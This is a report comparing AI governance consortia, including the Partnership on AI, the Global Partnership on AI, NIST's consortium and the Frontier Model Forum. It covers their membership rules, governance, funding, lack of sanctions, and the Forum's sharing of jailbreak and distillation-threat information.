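# AI governance consortia: members, membership tiers and the enforcement of shared standards

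## What is an AI governance consortium, and what kinds are there?

An AI governance consortium is a body that organisations join to write or promote standards for the safe development and use of artificial intelligence. Its members may be companies, charities, universities or governments. They remain independent, and some compete fiercely with each other, but they share a secretariat and working groups and endorse common documents, such as a method for testing models or a list of recommended precautions. Most consortia call the organisations they have formally admitted "members", but the Partnership on AI calls them "partners".

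The Partnership on AI, set up by technology companies, civil society organisations and academics in 2016, is the oldest of the well-known consortia. A group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Three more came in 2023, the year after the release of ChatGPT. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, founded the Frontier Model Forum. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, announced its own consortium, and IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI development. In July 2026, the chip maker Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source security tools.

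The terms "multi-stakeholder network" and "self-regulation" are easy to confuse. A multi-stakeholder network is a consortium whose members come from several sectors, while self-regulation means that an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. A consortium made up only of frontier labs that writes its own safety rules is self-regulating but not multi-stakeholder. A network in which charities hold half the board seats is multi-stakeholder, and whether it also counts as self-regulation depends on how much its member companies influence the result.

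### Regulators, standards organisations and pledges

A consortium's rules bind only its members, who joined on terms they accepted. A regulator, such as an aviation authority, gets its powers from legislation, and its rules bind every firm in the field, with or without the firm's consent.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance's 2026 launch statement, named some 120 inaugural partners, from Amazon and Microsoft to the research group EleutherAI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had failed to convince the two labs, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out because he feared attackers would turn open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) into weapons. Amodei argued for mandatory safety testing of all AI models, which no alliance can impose on non-members.

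A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that uses powers granted by law to police its members, under the supervision of a public agency. The usual example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. US law requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that disagrees with it cannot resign and carry on that business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modelling their planned body on FINRA. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, however, they intend to run it without government oversight, whereas FINRA's power over its members comes from government.

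ISO, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, is a formal standards organisation. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and a draft becomes an ISO standard only after expert committees have worked on it and the national bodies have voted. A consortium picks its own members and can publish as soon as its board agrees, so it is usually faster, but readers decide how much weight to give its documents. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The two kinds of body often work in sequence. For example, one group in the NIST consortium is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems, which NIST plans to submit to the formal process led by the private sector.

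A pledge is a promise that several parties sign on one occasion. Unlike a consortium, it has signatories rather than members, and it normally has no staff, budget or admissions procedure. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here means AI; Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term the same day.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor what those models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but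 it contains no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

The distinction between a pledge and a consortium can be unclear. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. With that committee and a secretariat, the accord would be close to being a consortium.

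### What consortia do

Consortia hold meetings, write guidance, share confidential information, issue certifications, and discipline members. The burden on members rises steeply from the first of these activities to the last.

Convening means bringing together people who would otherwise not talk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries, hosts one example, the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership has a community of more than 500 specialists from government, industry, academia and civil society, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Participants give up little beyond some staff time.

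AI governance consortia typically produce guidance. The first of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates, for example, is to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security. A company can easily agree to such guidance, especially if it describes what the company already does. The guidance becomes expensive only if following it means delaying a product or paying for tests.

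Sharing confidential information demands more of members, because the useful information is about failures. The Forum's mandates include this too. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes a more detailed scheme, the Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is still a proposal out for comment. SAFE would collect AI incidents and near misses in confidence, notify the affected parties, and turn recurring failures into security controls that everyone can use. For each incident, investigators might want to preserve the prompts, the logs, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a complete timeline. They would also ask whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a control that the developer relied on. Members could therefore have to disclose a lot to a body that includes their rivals and suppliers.

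In certification, an auditor checks a particular product or company against a standard and is free to pass or fail it. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, is at the preparatory stage of writing testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for auditing AI models and systems. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company.

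Discipline means imposing a sanction for breaking a rule, such as bad publicity, a fine, the loss of a label or expulsion. Of the six bodies introduced above, only the NIST consortium publicly describes anything similar, and it concerns what members say about their membership. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their role only in set wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. NIST promises "appropriate action" against members who go further, and wants to clear members' opinion articles before publication. These rules protect NIST's name from companies that might present membership as proof of safety. The FAQs contain no rule against building a dangerous model.

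### Charity or trade association

Three of the six bodies are American non-profits, and each has one or both of two legal forms named after paragraphs of the US tax code.

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. The IRS, the US tax authority, requires it to operate exclusively for purposes such as charity, education or science, and forbids it to operate for the benefit of private interests. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities, and it may not take part in election campaigns. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, so it treats its main corporate funding as unconditional charitable contributions. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* states that the companies get no goods or services in exchange.

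A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, which in practice usually means a trade association. It promotes the common business interest of its members and may lobby without limit on matters relevant to that purpose, though it may have to either tell members what share of their dues went to lobbying or pay a tax on that money. It must benefit a whole line of business, and the IRS explains that an association that only performs services for individual firms does not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum has this form but chooses not to lobby, though the tax code would allow it.

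The AI Alliance has one organisation of each kind. Its Community is a 501(c)(3) that any organisation can join for free if it works on at least one project. Its Industry Association is a 501(c)(6) whose members pay annual dues.

Neither legal form determines whether a consortium can discipline its members. The tax code lists professional football leagues in the same paragraph as trade associations, and American leagues have readily fined their clubs. But the form does affect the incentives. A charity that rebuked a reckless partner would clearly be acting within its public purpose, but the partner could stop giving. A trade association is legally required to depend on its members, since the IRS's *Exemption requirements* for business leagues include "meaningful membership support". It could argue that expelling a reckless lab protects the other members' reputations, which is clearly a common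 business interest. But it would have to convince a board of the lab's peers, and it would then lose the lab's money.

The other three bodies are set up differently. Countries join the Global Partnership on AI through an exchange of letters with the OECD. Organisations join the NIST consortium by signing a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a research contract with the agency. The Open Secure AI Alliance is an initiative under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The foundation took over the alliance's governance from Nvidia on 2 September 2026.

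### Six bodies compared

| Body | Who may join | Who governs | Who pays | Any sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies and non-profits, with board approval | Board with equal numbers from companies and non-profits | Philanthropies and companies | None described |
| Global Partnership on AI | Countries, by consensus of existing members | Member countries, with an OECD secretariat | Member countries | None described |
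| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations with relevant expertise, after screening | NIST | Members contribute staff, data, models or facilities | "Appropriate action" over public statements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Firms that build frontier models | Board of member representatives | Member firms | None described |
| AI Alliance | Any organisation (Community); companies (Association) | Boards, plus a steering committee from 20 member organisations | Association members | None described |
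| Open Secure AI Alliance | Governments, companies and researchers, by open invitation | Linux Foundation, as THE Journal reported | No dues described; partners contribute software | None described |

"None described" means only that a consortium's public pages mention no penalty, and its bylaws may well contain an expulsion clause. Still, a penalty that outsiders have never heard of does little to reassure them. Consortia are more open about admission, and half of these bodies publicly say that they screen or vote on applicants. The Global Partnership on AI requires countries to "meet and sustain" its conditions, which include adherence to the OECD's recommendation on AI, but does not describe what happens to a country that stops meeting them.

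Consortia also vary in how much the groups that govern them overlap with those that fund them. At the Frontier Model Forum, the same firms do both. Companies hold half the seats on the Partnership on AI's board, and philanthropies help fund the organisation. NIST answers to the US government, so members of its consortium can't overrule it, but the government can change its policy. The consortium was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when NIST dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and adoption to the goals. NIST had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The old consortium had more than 280 member organisations. The NIST membership list includes Anthropic, Apple, Carnegie Mellon University, the non-profit Center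 for AI Safety, and Beck's Superior Hybrids, which sells seed corn.

### Two partnerships with similar names

People often confuse the Partnership on AI (PAI) with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the similar abbreviations add to the confusion. The Global Partnership is not the international branch of the Partnership on AI. European officials also use "GPAI" to mean general-purpose AI.

The quickest way to tell AI governance consortia apart is by whether companies can join. Microsoft helped fund the Partnership on AI at the start and had a seat on its first board, alongside directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy. The company cannot join the Global Partnership on AI, because its members are governments (46 countries and the European Union). Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on 15 June 2020.

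Some of the confusion comes from the Global Partnership's description of itself as "multistakeholder", a word used in OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Business, trade unions and civil society have representatives on its Council and attend the Plenary, the twice-yearly meeting that approves the work programme and decides on new members. In the Plenary they are observers, who may speak but have no say in its decisions. By the definition given earlier, the Partnership on AI is a multi-stakeholder network, and the Global Partnership is a club of governments that consults widely.

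The distinction affects whether a standard can be enforced. A government that belongs to the Global Partnership can pass a domestic law that binds its companies. The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum have companies as members but no legal power over them. Suppose one of them required labs to hold back each new model for two months of testing, which could cost a lab sales to its competitors. A lab could sign, release its model early and remain a member, and neither body's public description of itself provides for a penalty.

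## How do the Partnership on AI and the Global Partnership on AI choose members and take decisions?

AI researchers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in late 2016. The Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates its start as a multi-stakeholder organisation to 2017, when six directors from non-profits joined the board. The companies also had six seats, one of which Google and DeepMind held in turn, and the bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits.

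Because companies and non-profits have equal numbers of directors on the Partnership on AI's board, neither side can pass a motion alone if the board decides by simple majority. Expelling a company would need the vote of at least one company director, and weakening guidance for the companies' benefit would need the vote of at least one non-profit director. Equal representation therefore stops companies from capturing the Partnership, but it also makes it hard for the Partnership to discipline them.

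About five years after Partnership on AI began, its founders lost their exclusive claim to the company seats on its board. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* opened those seats to any for-profit organisation and set out a plan to expand the board to 18 directors over three years. Six directors joined in 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*. They came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Brown University, the University of Pretoria, the Ford Foundation, the bank Capital One, and Microsoft. Microsoft is one of the founders, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was chairing the board when it changed the bylaws.

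An organisation can apply to join the Partnership on AI at any time of year, and the board votes on each application. The published procedure includes no test of conduct, such as proof that a lab evaluates its models before release. The Partnership's *Our Partners* put the number of partners at 142 in mid-2026, up from 128 in 2024. They range from the BBC, IKEA and Mastercard to UNICEF and the Oxford Internet Institute. One group of ten new partners included the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are partners, but Anthropic and xAI do not appear on the list in the Partnership's review of 2025.

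### One class of partner, several informal ranks

All partners are formally equal, and the only official difference is that companies must contribute money every year to remain partners, while non-profits do not. The Partnership classes this money as a gift but has also called it "membership dues". Companies get few benefits from paying that non-profits don't get for free. For example, every partner gets an automatic place at the annual Partner Forum, while outsiders have to apply, according to Partnership on AI's *2025 PAI Partner Forum* (2025).

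All partners have the same title, but a small charity that attends occasional workshops has far less access and influence than an organisation with someone on the board or a steering committee. The board has 18 directors for 142 partners, so at most about one partner in eight can have a seat. Steering committees sit below the board and guide particular programmes. The committee on AI and philanthropy, launched in 2024, had 18 members, including people from Amazon Web Services, Google's charitable arm and critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute. One member, Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation, joined the board the same year.

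Funding creates another rank among members. Companies supplied 80% of the Partnership's revenue in 2024 and 53% in 2025, while philanthropy's share rose from 14% to 47%. The percentages don't show how much of this shift came from foundations giving more and how much from companies giving less. If companies gave the same amount in both years, foundations gave about five times as much in 2025 as in 2024. If foundations gave the same amount, companies cut their giving by about four-fifths. Either way, the Partnership relied on companies for more than half its revenue, and losing a large corporate donor would do more damage than losing a charity.

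The Partnership has a rule to limit this influence. Directors approve the overall research strategy and oversee the organisation, but they do not decide what an individual project finds or recommends. The Partnership on AI says this is meant to stop directors from dictating results, including results that go against the founding companies' profits. The rule should protect a report once work has begun, but it does less to protect a topic that nobody takes up, because the directors still approve the strategy. In October 2020, a week after a US congressional committee published a long report on the monopoly power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said that the organisation had neither produced research nor formed a steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. There is no evidence that the board blocked the subject,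 but a rule about results would not have prevented it from doing so.

### What partners have to do

The Partnership asks its partners to attend meetings, share their expertise, help staff write guidance, sit on steering committees, and help educate the public and policymakers. It also asks them to apply its research and best practices inside their own organisations, which can include running pilot programmes and adopting its recommendations. Only this last request could oblige a company to change a product. The Partnership publishes no deadline for it and no penalty for ignoring it, and a company that reads a recommendation and shelves it remains a partner in good standing. (How many companies have in fact followed the guidance is a separate question, taken up later.)

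The Partnership asked more of organisations that chose to support its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of practices for making and sharing AI-generated images, audio and video responsibly. Each had to write a case study showing how it had applied the framework, and the Partnership published 16 of these in 2024, from Adobe, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC among others. It is easy to check whether a case study exists, unlike whether an organisation has adopted recommendations. But the requirement was modest, since supporters picked their own examples and described their own conduct, and the Partnership has not said what would have happened to one that sent nothing. The Partnership analysed case studies from only 18 supporters, out of well over a hundred partners, and it could ask more of them because the rest did not have to agree.

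### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international organisation that defends digital and human rights, joined the Partnership on AI around the autumn of 2019. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, Access Now said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and argued that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned on 13 October 2020.

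In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership on AI. It said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It added that partners disagreed so radically that their joint work was of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

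Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that early results were starting to show. The only example for which she named companies was a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw, in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. She also said that work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to say which companies. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact and is not always best placed to take a position.

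Her point about time is fair, since two years is short for any standards body. Her examples are weaker. A company gives up very little by entering a challenge to detect deepfakes, whereas Access Now wanted an end to a product that companies were selling. Amazon and Microsoft, both founders of the Partnership, were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. They suspended sales to US police in June 2020, but the timing, during the largest protests in US history, suggests they were responding to the protests rather than to anything the Partnership had done.

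The Partnership had opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, but on facial recognition it published an educational resource and took no position. The simpler explanation is that it publishes what its partners can agree on, which left it little to publish because the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for bans, were partners too. The more cynical explanation is that it was protecting two of its founders. I doubt the difference would have mattered much to Access Now, which would have been disappointed either way.

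Non-profits already made up more than half of the Partnership's members in 2020, so Access Now's complaint was not about their number. Resigning was the strongest sanction Access Now had, but the companies lost nothing by it. The Partnership lost a critic but no income, because charities pay no annual contribution. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which VentureBeat counted as members in 2020, are also missing from the 2025 list of partners. They may have left for other reasons, and the ACLU stayed.

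### How a country joins the Global Partnership

The Global Partnership on AI has stricter membership requirements, at least formally. An applicant country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts on the subject, and agree to pay EUR 20,000 a year. It completes a form, which goes unedited to every existing member, and may attend meetings while it waits for a decision. All existing members must agree to admit it.

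Joining can take years. Egypt has adhered to the OECD recommendation since 2021 and, before it became a member, attended the Global Partnership's 2024 summit in Belgrade, a ministerial meeting in Paris in February 2025 and a Council meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Sada El-Balad's *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Its first meeting as a member was to be the Plenary in Paris on 8 and 9 December 2026, according to *مصر تشارك لأول مرة بعضوية الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي في اجتماع باريس* (السيد, 2026). The OECD's count of 46 countries dates from February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, so Egypt brings the total to at least 47, plus the European Union. China is not a member.

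Human rights organisations have long criticised the governments of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, so the existing members evidently don't read the human rights condition very strictly. Countries may also have reasons to join that have little to do with AI. When Croatia's government approved a letter of intent in January 2026, tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI* described membership as one of the conditions for entering the OECD. That gives existing members leverage over an applicant, but they lose most of it once the applicant joins.

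### The merger with the OECD

Until 2024 the Global Partnership had its own governing bodies, and the OECD only hosted its secretariat. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes a Council of ministers, which had the final say and admitted new members by a two-thirds vote. A Steering Committee drew up work plans and set up working groups, and people from outside government held six of its eleven seats. Between 100 and 150 experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They served as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, and volunteered six to eight hours a month. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them.

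The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD to host the Global Partnership was due to expire in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months while a working group, initially of 18 members, looked for a solution. The group offered two options, which were to keep the existing structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or to create a joint body with the OECD under the Global Partnership's name (GPAI, 2024). Members chose the joint body in March 2024, and ministers announced it in New Delhi that July. It started with 44 countries. Six of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) were not OECD members, but the rules guarantee them an equal footing with OECD members.

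The merger made the Global Partnership cheaper to run. Previously, members each contributed EUR 54,000 to the old secretariat. Now the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute, pays for most of the work, and only countries outside the OECD owe the EUR 20,000 fee. If Egypt is included, nine countries owe it, which would bring in EUR 180,000 a year. No government could put the organisation in financial trouble by withholding its fee, so the Global Partnership has much less reason than the Partnership on AI to avoid angering a member.

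GPAI's Plenary now takes all decisions by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision that a two-thirds vote would have carried under the old admission rule. The Council meets at ministerial level to give general direction and endorse what the Plenary has done. A Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings but cannot decide anything. People from outside government have seats on it, whereas they previously held a majority on a committee that ran the work.

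Members also merged their network of experts with the OECD's. The support centres, now in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, each have a seat on the Steering Group and depend on their national governments for funding. They can run projects the Plenary has not adopted, but must publish them under a separate, affiliated brand after giving members three weeks to comment. Only work the Plenary approves carries the Global Partnership's own name.

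### How companies take part without joining

Business representatives observe the Global Partnership's Plenary and sit on its Steering Group, where they can propose projects and agenda items. A company's engineers can also serve in the expert community if a government nominates them or the secretariat invites them. Companies have no vote, but this limits them less than it might seem, because someone who drafts a technical report in an expert group may well shape it more than a diplomat who approves it months later.

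Influence in the other direction is weaker. At the Council meeting in February 2026, GPAI (2026) listed among its priorities wider use of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies. Companies that take part report on their own practices. The other priorities included tracking national AI policies, collecting data on computing capacity, analysing AI agents and writing a policy toolkit. This work could help governments write laws, but it doesn't oblige governments or companies to do anything.

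### The US consortium

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium, run by the standards agency NIST, resembles neither partnership, and its members do not elect a board. It launched with a little over 200 organisations. NIST collected statements from a wide range of early members, including the oil company BP, the Cleveland Clinic, California's technology department, and the model-testing groups METR and Apollo Research.

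Members' research agreements require them to contribute work, but not to change how they run their own businesses. One small member, Civic Hacker, listed its contribution as "personnel, software, prototypes, and memos". Some members had an obvious commercial interest in taking part. Firms such as BABL AI and Credo AI sell audits or governance tools, and they benefit from knowing early how NIST intends to measure AI systems. Backpack Healthcare introduced itself as the only paediatric mental health company in the consortium, the kind of claim that NIST's publicity restrictions are meant to limit.

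The members also had little control over the consortium's purpose. In its statement, Adobe welcomed the chance to advance President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and later that year NIST gave the institute its present name, often shortened to CAISI. In May 2026 the consortium's name and goals also changed, and NIST called for new members. Organisations that had joined to work on safety could stay on the new terms or leave.

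### Breadth and the power to bind

The US consortium has the most members and sets no requirements for their conduct. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot make a lab delay a model. The Partnership on AI has about half as many members, drawn from more countries, and its board could in theory expel one. Half the board comes from companies, so it is unlikely to do so, and an expelled lab could carry on as before.

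The Global Partnership is unusual because its members are governments. If they agreed that labs must test models before release, and each passed a law requiring it, the rule would bind companies in at least 47 countries. But each new member adds another government that can refuse, and the countries with the largest AI industries would have the most to lose by agreeing. The Global Partnership has kept to reports, tools and voluntary codes, on which consensus is easier to reach.

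A body with broad membership can still create obligations. The Synthetic Media Framework let willing partners take on a duty that others could decline, and a group of governments could do the same, but the least careful company is the least likely to volunteer. A narrower body can ask more of all its members. The Frontier Model Forum admits only frontier labs, so it has far fewer interests to reconcile than the Partnership on AI, and it has no civil society members that might resign in protest, as Access Now did from the Partnership.

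## How do company-run bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum admit members, and what do members get?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It has admitted only two companies since, Amazon and Meta, whose arrival the Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024. Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Forum publishes tests of an applicant's conduct. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must:

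- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or to deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release;
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society;
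- commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

Outsiders can check the published guidelines more easily than anything else on this list. The guidelines are usually a frontier AI framework, in which a company names the severe risks its models might create, sets capability thresholds that call for extra care, and explains how it will test whether a model has reached them and what safeguards it will then add. Every member has published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But the admission criteria do not specify where the thresholds should lie, so a lab could still qualify with thresholds too high for any of its models to reach.

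A lab can meet the requirement on reviews, which looks the most demanding because delaying a release costs money, without showing that a review has ever caused a delay. It only has to show that its process could lead to one. The criteria also don't specify who has the final word, so a lab whose chief executive can overrule the reviewers would probably pass.

The four founders did not have to apply. They were already in place when the Forum drew up its criteria and application process for new members, which it did between July 2023 and June 2024, according to its tax return for that year, republished online by Siviq. The Forum does not publicly describe any later check that members still meet the criteria. Only the financial commitment has a time limit, which is three years. If the founders' three years began at the launch, they ended in July 2026, and Amazon's and Meta's will end in May 2027.

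### What counts as a frontier model

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of dangerous capabilities. A model can therefore qualify even if models released in the past year outperform it.

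*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to Congress by the Forum's executive director, reports that the leading models scored about 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, at the start of 2025 and about 80% at the start of 2026. If a company had released a model in January 2026 that scored 70%, the model would have trailed the leaders of the time (Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) by about ten points. The Forum would still have counted it as a frontier model, because it would have compared it only with models that had been in wide use since January 2025 or earlier, and the best of those scored about 60%.

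By the spring of 2027 the three leaders will themselves have been available for a year, and the 70% model will no longer count, although nothing about it has changed. It would drop out sooner if any model released during 2025 scored above 70%, because that model would reach its first anniversary earlier. (A real assessment would use several benchmarks.)

The Forum deliberately chose a broader definition than the one it used at its launch, to include more companies that could contribute. The definition still concerns models, but the membership test requires only that a company can develop *or deploy* them at scale, so a cloud provider that serves other firms' frontier models could qualify without training one.

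When Meserole testified on 4 June 2026, the members were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists no later admission up to that summer. Executives from all six companies except Meta supplied comments for a Forum release in November 2026, but there is no public sign that Meta has left. Elon Musk's company xAI is not a member, though it signed the White House accord in September alongside four Forum members and probably meets the capability test. The Forum does not publish applications or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI ever applied or whether the safety tests have ever kept a company out.

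### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

According to the tax return, only voting members can appoint directors, and each appoints one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company. Most work on policy. Anthropic's director, for example, is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. They can speak for their employers in a joint document, but other executives probably decide when a model is ready for release.

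Outsiders have no seat in the Forum's governance. The launch announcement, which Longterm Wiki (2023) reproduces, promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of member representatives. The tax return classes four of the five voting directors as independent, which on that form means roughly that the Forum does not pay them. All four worked for member companies, and the fifth was apparently Meserole. The Forum also reported having no whistleblower policy, a minor gap at a time when it had only just begun to hire staff.

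Members' fees pay for almost everything. The Forum took in $2,000,000 in dues in its first year and about $1,100 from other sources. It has not published its fee, which may be $500,000 a year per member. Four founders paying that amount would account for the first-year dues, and six members would account for the $3 million that the annual report gives for fiscal 2025. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of its first year, which looks like one company's unpaid fee.

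A membership fee of half a million dollars a year would not deter any company that can afford to train a frontier model. The money matters more to the Forum, which would lose about a sixth of its income if one member left. It could have absorbed that loss for a while, because it ended its first year with net assets of about $975,000, almost as much as it had spent. About a fifth of its spending was on legal fees. Lawyers and members' technical experts then worked for about a year on the agreement that gives members their main benefit.

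### The information-sharing agreement

All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. The first is vulnerabilities, or weaknesses in a model that an attacker could exploit, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data). The second is threats, or attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, so a member might share signs that identify a hacking group. The third is capabilities of concern, which are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or mounting cyberattacks.

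Members share information voluntarily, and only members may receive it. They may use it only for safety and security, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For example, a lab may use a rival's finding to test its own models or to create synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap. Using the finding to make a product more capable would break the agreement, but the Forum has not explained how it would detect this.

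In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information on security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the scheme to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum does not disclose how many items members have exchanged, who supplied them or what changed as a result. In May it said the information had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no example. In the closest thing to a public example, which predates the agreement, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

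There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Criminals can use a working jailbreak as easily as a safety team can, and the Forum argues that companies stop sharing when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. For the same reason, it wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company tells a public authority that something has gone wrong, often because the law requires it. If telling a rival about a weakness triggered a duty to tell a regulator, companies would probably tell rivals less.

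The drawback is that six companies could know about a dangerous capability while the government did not. Meserole noted that many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. But both the Forum and those channels depend on companies choosing to disclose, and companies have the strongest motive to keep quiet about their most embarrassing failures.

### Stopping others from copying members' models

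By April 2026 members were also using the channel to protect their models from adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and labs do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, an outsider extracts large numbers of answers from a lab's model, in breach of its terms of service, and trains a rival model on them.

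Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, and cheap imitations can take their customers. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude through distillation.

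The Forum presents copying as a safety problem. It published a brief on the subject, *Adversarial Distillation*, in February 2026, and Meserole made the case to Congress that June. A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its capabilities without its safeguards. Hackers working for a foreign state could then use the copy, and so could anyone else if its developer releases it openly.

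This argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much of a rival's progress comes from copying, and the three labs had not published evidence of that by April. The labs would also have a commercial motive without the safety one, because a copy with excellent safeguards would be much less dangerous but would still undercut the original on price.

Information about the copying of models probably counts as a "threat" under the agreement, since it concerns unauthorised access to a model. Members may use information shared through the Forum only for safety and security, but this rule does little to separate safety motives from commercial ones here, because catching a copier serves both. Uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what the companies share about copying.

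### What the public gets and what members get

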